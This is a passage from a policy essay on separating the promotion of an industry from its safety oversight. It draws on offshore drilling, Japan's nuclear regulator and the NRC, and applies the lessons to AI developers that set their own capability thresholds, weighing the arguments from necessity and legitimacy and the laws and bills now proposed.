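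After the 2010 oil spill, President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which found that political and industry pressure had often pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) towards development. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to have a documented system for managing safety risks. The industry objected, and the rule was not adopted until September 2010, five months after the disaster. A proposal to collect more data on accidents failed when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. MMS's budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or fell over twenty years in which deepwater production boomed.

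The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that nine of 19 employees in a programme that took royalties in the form of oil and gas had accepted gifts from the industry. Two of the nine had also had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These employees collected revenue and did not inspect rigs, although the scandal is often cited as an explanation for the spill. A second report, in May 2010, was more relevant to safety. Inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies, and one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there.

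The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Its well, Macondo, released roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) be split into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. The split was complete by October 2011.

The National Commission considered this an improvement but wanted much more protection for the safety regulator. It recommended an independent agency within the department, with a technically qualified director appointed for five or six years and engineers paid on a scale like the NRC's. According to KUNC (2011), co-chair Bob Graham said that regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and that the department lacked the expertise to enforce its rules.

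Carrigan argues that the break-up was largely symbolic. The revenue staff had always worked separately, mostly in Colorado. The leasing and safety bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans building and kept using the same computer system, and a task force identified 49 points where they still depended on each other. But Walter Cruickshank, who spent more than 40 years at the US offshore regulators, told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that a separate bureau made one important difference by automatically giving safety its own representative at regular meetings with the department's political leaders. Before that, safety had mostly come up after an accident.

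Leasing and safety were separate for less than fifteen years. On 10 July 2026, the department merged the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, leaving only the revenue office separate. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* cites duplicated management and computer systems as reasons for the merger, and attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to companies' operational failures. It also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

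The department is right that company mistakes were the immediate cause, but the National Commission also concluded that oversight needed fundamental reform. The merger came amid heavy staff cuts. Northey and Stevenson report that the two bureaus' combined staff had fallen from 1,500 to about 1,000, and that the administration proposed cutting it further to 874. When the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska warned publicly that his office had fallen "below sustainable levels", the administration put him on leave. Seven weeks after the merger, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that the new agency's acting director was about to join Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well.

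### Japan's regulator inside the trade ministry

In 2001 Japan placed its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to double-check NISA's work, but it had few staff and could only advise.

NISA itself sometimes promoted nuclear power. Before public meetings about a new type of fuel, its officials asked power companies to send employees and arrange for people to speak in favour, as a government-appointed panel confirmed in 2011.

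A more serious failure concerned tsunamis. A later parliamentary inquiry found that by 2006, NISA and TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, knew that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power to the plant. NISA neither ordered changes nor told the public. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, more than five metres above the ground around its oldest reactors. It gave NISA that estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami nearly as high flooded the plant. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

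In July 2012 the parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident man-made. It found that power companies had used their superior technical knowledge to dominate the regulators. In 1993, for example, the advisory Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the companies to draft its reasons for not preparing for a long blackout. The inquiry warned that renaming institutions would not solve such problems. Two weeks earlier, parliament had passed the law creating a new regulator.

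The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 under the environment ministry, with five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. It wrote stricter rules and applied them to existing plants, and no reactor restarted under those rules until August 2015. In November 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. But the authority still depends on companies for data. During the Tsuruga review, officials found that the operator had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application.

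### What separation changed

Japan offers the best evidence that separation can work, because its new regulator refused to approve the restart of a reactor that the owner badly wanted to run again. But Japan also changed the rules, the staff and the law, and the public had just lived through a disaster, so the refusal can't be attributed to the change in structure alone.

The NRC's record shows that a regulator can favour the industry even without a promotional role. In 2001 it suspected cracks in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant and wanted an inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the steel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the cost to the owner.

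The offshore split is hard to judge because it changed so little. American waters had no comparable blowout during the nearly fifteen years it lasted, but such disasters are rare. If they happened once every 30 years on average, the chance of going fifteen years without one would be 61% (e^(−15/30)).

Comparisons across agencies support separation in general. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes perform worse, largely because they more often have to take conflicting stances towards the people and companies they deal with. The correlation doesn't prove that splitting an agency would improve it, since agencies with many programmes may have harder jobs. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail*, accepts that multipurpose regulators do worse on average but argues that combining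 the roles is sometimes still better. When two agencies shared responsibility for offshore oil before 1982, Congress complained of neglect, duplication and disputes over jurisdiction.

Whatever their structure, agencies also respond to what politicians want. Carrigan counted 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation that included MMS testimony between 1982 and 1995, but only one between 1996 and 2009. Both parties wanted more drilling in the later period. An independent safety bureau would have faced the same politicians, though its objections might have been harder to ignore.

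### Too much caution

Many supporters of nuclear power think separation went too far and left the NRC with no incentive to see reactors built. The developer NuScale said it spent more than $500 million developing its small reactor design and preparing it for NRC approval. President Trump's May 2025 order on reforming the NRC noted that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

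That comparison overstates the NRC's responsibility. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, so for decades the NRC had few applications to approve. But a safety regulator does have an incentive to be overcautious, because people blame it for accidents and rarely for power stations that were never built.

The earlier calculation of when to declare a crossing shows how this could affect AI. In its first example, society's trigger was a 1% probability and the company's was 20%. A regulator that counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the cost would act at 0.1% and restrict many safe models. Excessive caution can also kill people. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its reactors made homes colder, which caused more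 deaths than the nuclear accident.

Congress responded to the complaints about the NRC with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The NRC's new statement, adopted in January 2025, refers to "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Trump's order then set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear development, which is close to the job Congress gave the AEC in 1954.

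The NRC has since proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It also proposed replacing its requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with defined dose thresholds. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets applicants rely on test data from the Energy and War Departments' demonstration reactors. The NRC will still evaluate each commercial project independently, and applicants must identify relevant differences from the demonstration reactor (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

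Reusing good data is sensible, but some of it will now come from the department that inherited the AEC's promotional work. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Congress and the president have made the NRC partly responsible for the industry's growth, but they have not recreated the AEC, because the NRC remains a separate agency and does not build or fund reactors.

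### How AI differs

The conflict of interest is more direct at an AI company than at any of these agencies. The two people who approve Anthropic's releases hold billions of dollars of its shares. Officials at the AEC, MMS and NISA had to worry about their careers and political superiors, but they did not own the reactors and wells they approved.

A frontier developer therefore resembles BP more than it resembles MMS. The National Commission listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk at Macondo. A safer alternative was available in every case, and the riskier choice saved time in at least seven. The Commission's table lists MMS's approval for only one of the nine. MMS was a weak regulator, but it still provided a second check that most AI releases lack.

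In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that early risk analysis of nuclear systems established risk thresholds that society accepted, whereas AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions that should be democratic. However, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which set some of the nuclear thresholds, also had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Still, it set them under a law passed by Congress, and opponents could challenge it at hearings and in court.

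*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Merlin Stein and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, and suggests that the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. The failures at MMS and NISA support the point about staffing, because a regulator without enough experts has to accept the industry's account.

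### Separating the roles in AI

The easiest change would be to take release decisions away from executives responsible for the product. Amazon currently includes the executive in charge of the model's developers in those decisions. A stronger arrangement would give the final decision to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. That person would also need a separate budget for staff and computing power, so that nobody in Milton Shaw's position could underfund the safety research. Cruickshank's experience suggests also giving that person a permanent place at the meetings where executives plan releases, before they choose a launch date.

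OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, comes closest to separating promotion from regulation. But when the separation is internal, everyone still depends on the same company's success, as did the Boeing engineers who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

A second option is for an outside body to set the thresholds, and the emergency cooling dispute suggests how. The body could publish a draft threshold with the evidence behind it, then let critics question the developers' experts in public, with closed sessions for details that would help an attacker. A developer would then find it much harder to reword a threshold just as one of its models approached it.

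The hearings and final decision on emergency cooling took about two years, which is far too long to wait for an AI threshold that several generations of models might exceed in the meantime. The AEC kept its interim limit in force during the hearings, and an AI regulator could do the same. The regulator would also need the power to demand unpublished test results, or developers could withhold the most important evidence, as TEPCO did with its tsunami estimate.

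It also matters which organization houses a safety body. The National Commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute to supplement the government regulator, and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. But the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the Petroleum Institute. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning could avoid that mistake by keeping its staff and budget separate from the companies' lobbying.

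Governments could also move their testers out of departments that promote AI. The US tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which Trump ordered in July 2025 to run a programme promoting exports of American AI. The department had already given the Center the job of opposing foreign regulation of American technology that the department considers burdensome. A finding that an American model is dangerous could hurt exports that the Center's own department is trying to increase.

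Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar problem because it belongs to the department responsible for growing the country's technology industry. Its December report on Astra shows that testers in such a department can still publish unwelcome results. But the British department has less to lose from criticism of an American company's model than the US Commerce Department does.

Moving the tester to another department would not be enough if that department also wanted to promote AI, or if political leaders could punish unwelcome findings. The National Commission's proposals for offshore drilling offer some protection. A director with a fixed term would be harder to replace after a bad report, competitive pay would help the agency keep its experts, and fees set by law would give it money that a developer couldn't withhold. Staff would also need protection, because the director's fixed term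 would not help someone in the position of the Alaska safety official.

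## Temporary necessity or lasting lack of legitimacy

Governments could separate promotion from safety in nuclear power and offshore oil because they already had agencies that did both. No government had such an agency for AI in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. Defenders of self-set thresholds say developers took on a job that nobody else could do yet, while critics say developers never had the right to take it on. They disagree about legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind or endanger other people, rather than the skill to make them well.

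### The argument from necessity

The case for letting companies go first has four premises:

1. Someone had to set thresholds before dangerous models arrived.
2. Only developers had the models, the test results and the staff to do it.
3. Legislatures were slow, and a detailed law written early would probably have set the wrong thresholds.
4. Companies could try out safety practices, and governments could then make the successful ones compulsory.

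Karnofsky wanted company policies to be a "testbed" for regulation. If political support for AI safety grew, he hoped lawmakers would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum. If it didn't, those practices might be the best anyone could get. He has since found that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety measure would slow the industry, so they find it much easier to require something developers already do.

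Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, defends California's SB 53 because it doesn't prescribe what a safety framework must contain. As Gallagher summarises his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Anthropic's history gives some support for this view. The company replaced its 2023 threshold for autonomous replication after thirteen months, and Congress would probably have taken much longer to amend a statute. But a legislature can instead give an agency the power to set and update thresholds, as Congress did with car safety standards.

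In June 2026, Amodei said it had been hard to persuade policymakers to do anything about AI. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore focused on measures such as transparency laws, which he said were not enough but had felt like all that was possible. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him complaining that legislation "moves very slowly". The industry caused some of that slowness, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047.

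Developers also had only part of the relevant knowledge. They knew the most about what their models could do, but much of the expertise on biological weapons is in governments and universities. And knowing how capable a model is doesn't settle how much danger the public should have to accept from it.

### The argument from legitimacy

Critics who see a lasting problem start from different premises:

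1. Nobody should judge a case in which they have a stake.
2. People whom a decision exposes to serious danger should have some say in it, at least through representatives, and the public has had almost none over capability thresholds.
3. Good decisions don't make up for these defects.

In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied the rule against judging one's own case to London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence. The college was entitled to half of such fines, and Coke ruled that it could not be both a judge and a party. A frontier developer has a larger stake because it keeps the revenue from every model it approves.

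The rule applies even when everyone is honest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but still thinks letting the industry shape its own regulation is a mistake. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule replies in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that constitutions routinely break this rule, often for good reasons. Legislatures set their own pay, for example, and judges often decide for themselves whether they are too biased to hear a case. But voters can remove legislators and higher courts can overrule judges, while the public can neither remove nor overrule Anthropic's chief executive.

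Consent is a harder standard to apply. Nobody can ask eight billion people to agree to a threshold. People who live near an airport never individually agreed to the risk of a crash either, but they have representatives who can write safety rules and courts that can enforce them. Even a very good American law would leave most of the people at risk unrepresented, since pathogens can cross borders, but Americans could at least vote for the lawmakers.

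Even if a company got 100 out of 100 release decisions right, the people whom a mistake would have harmed would still have had no way to object beforehand or replace the decision-makers afterwards. That is a real loss, but results also matter, and many people would reasonably prefer a competent company to an elected government that let a catastrophe happen.

### Participation, procedure and results

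Political science research on legitimacy helps separate these claims. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy that comes from people's participation in a decision from legitimacy that comes from good results. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added a third source, the quality of the procedure, including how open and accountable it is. Both were writing about the European Union, whose critics have long complained that experts make decisions with too little input from voters.

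A few years without a catastrophe prove little about whether developers' thresholds are strict enough, though developers would presumably prefer people to judge them on results. If the thresholds were so lax that they allowed a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be an 86% chance of three years without one (0.95³).

The companies have improved their procedures more than anything else. Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews let outsiders examine reasoning that used to be private. But Schmidt argues that although bad procedure can discredit everything else, good procedure can't make up for a lack of participation. If she is right, publishing more documents will not give a company the right to decide how much risk other people should face.

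Participation is where self-setting does worst. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts from universities, government, business and civil society. About 127 of them answered the question of who should set thresholds, on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement:

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
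|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The score of −1.03 looks like a clear rejection of the argument from necessity, though some respondents may have objected to governments taking over and not to companies going first. The respondents were experts, not a sample of the people at risk. They gave only moderate support (0.66) to taking input from the public, and some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Still, Schuett and colleagues found stronger agreement (1.54) with the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set than with almost any other statement in the survey.

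### When necessity runs out

Courts have an exception to the rule against judging one's own case. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court decided a dispute over federal judges' pay, although all its members had a stake in the outcome. Every other federal judge had one too, so the Court applied the rule of necessity, which allows a judge with an interest to hear a case if nobody else can.

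The same reasoning could excuse developers for setting their own thresholds in 2023, but only until someone else can set them. If necessity is the real justification, the practice should now be ending. Karnofsky seems to accept this. In February 2026 he wrote that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

California, New York and the European Union have made safety frameworks compulsory, though the duties they impose differ somewhat. The table includes the RAISE Act's terms as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes them.

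| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks, and give the EU's AI Office the framework and model reports |
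| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who sets the capability thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

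These laws do constrain developers. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer that makes a significant change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a high threshold satisfies the law as easily as a low one. The two states' fines are also tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, while 3% of a year's revenue would be roughly $2 billion.

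The EU went furthest in involving outsiders. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that independent experts and many other interested groups helped write the code. They wrote detailed rules for how a company should assess risk, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify its decision.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how the testbed plan can fail. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher reports that the compliance document is much thinner. It defines levels of risk but doesn't commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level.

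Anthropic therefore has a detailed voluntary policy that it can abandon without breaking SB 53's rule about following a published framework, and a binding compliance document that contains few commitments it could break. The commitment to pause that it dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked the company against its compliance document would probably find that it had complied.

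Anthropic can reasonably defend keeping its ambitious goals out of its statutory framework, as OpenAI also does, because its lawyers would want fewer such goals if each became a legal duty. SB 53 also protects the public somewhat by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but GovAI confirms that Anthropic published the separate framework to meet its statutory obligations.

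Even so, SB 53 was supposed to require tested practice, and at Anthropic it required something weaker. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht warned in July 2024 that companies would easily discard voluntary policies once they became inconvenient. Lawmakers could prevent this by specifying what a framework must contain, but SB 53 mostly lists the subjects a framework must cover.

### What Washington has done

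The federal government first moved towards leaving companies alone. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended on 20 March 2026 overriding state AI laws without adding any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

The US government then became much more involved. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. The White House's new task force on superintelligence has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

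Developers no longer have the only say over releases in the United States. But the government has not replaced their thresholds with public ones, and *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement. Involving elected officials helps with participation, but the procedure is worse in one respect than a company's published framework, because outsiders can read Anthropic's threshold and argue that a model has crossed it.

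Congress could give this a proper legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most discretion, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The original bill, introduced in July, was meant to set uniform national rules so that requirements would not vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally joined it.

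Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the evaluations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed on social media by letting technology companies regulate themselves.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to stop developers from setting their own thresholds. Developers would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says that "no industry gets to police itself".

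The bill has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the government would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in slightly less than 18 months.

In September 2026, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged the Senate, at a minimum, to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

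Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for the government to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei now says that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would have stopped the Commerce Department from setting standards for safe models.

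Governments have begun to take part in release decisions, but developers still write their own capability thresholds more than three years after the first framework.

### Who else could write the standard

Gallagher recommends American accounting as a model. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Its members have to cut ties with their former employers, and companies fund it through a compulsory fee. An AI version could hire people who understand AI models, and could revise thresholds faster than a legislature. The body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would also be private, but no public regulator would oversee it.

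The main objection is that companies can appeal to Congress against the board's decisions. In 1993 the accounting board proposed making companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Technology companies fought the plan, the Senate passed a resolution against it by 88 to 9 the next year, and the board backed down. It did not impose the rule until 2004, after the Enron scandal. Karpf's worry about evaluators' pay applies here too. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects outsiders who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff to end up applying there.

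Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, propose a market of private regulators. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk. Licensed private regulators would compete to devise ways of achieving those results, and each AI developer would have to submit to one of these regulators. Competition could produce better methods than a single agency would, and the government could revoke the licence of a regulator that failed.

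Developers who could choose their regulator would have a reason to choose the most lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The government might not notice a regulator's leniency in time, because a few years without a catastrophe would prove as little about a regulator as about a developer. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to buy.

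There may also be too few developers to support such a market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. But government testers need enough staff. The institute examined a proposal under which the US testing centre would evaluate every frontier model but could not block one. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre could leave models released without a complete evaluation.

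Neither private body has much more right than a developer to decide how much danger the public should accept, even if it has less of a conflict of interest. Elected lawmakers could make that decision, perhaps after hearing from the kind of panel that Schuett and colleagues' experts favoured. A standards board could then turn the decision into capability thresholds, using evidence developers were required to supply. Developers would still contribute their knowledge, but they would not decide how much risk other people should bear.

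### Conditions for an interim arrangement

Until such a body exists, developers will have to keep setting thresholds, because the alternative is to have none. Four conditions would make this defensible as a temporary arrangement, though they would not give the public a say in the thresholds, which it has lacked so far.

Developers' power to set their own thresholds needs an end date in law, perhaps two years away. Without one, a developer keeps that power for as long as it can delay a replacement, which gives it a reason to lobby for delay. Lawmakers would also have to plan for no outside body being ready by then. In that case, developers could keep or tighten their existing thresholds, but not loosen them.

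Developers should publish their reasons for changing a threshold, and their models' results under both the old and new wording, before the change takes effect. SB 53 gives them up to 30 days afterwards to publish their reasons.

Someone without a stake in the company should have to approve any change that loosens a threshold. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately. The workload would be manageable, since the nine changes compared earlier at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind took place over 21 months. Anthropic could start by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a vote on the wording of its thresholds.

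Finally, developers should have a duty to share what they know with whoever takes over setting the thresholds, including their threat models, test methods and unpublished results. Some of this would have to stay confidential. But if developers keep it to themselves, they can continue to claim that nobody else knows enough to set the thresholds, and the claim will be true because of their own secrecy.
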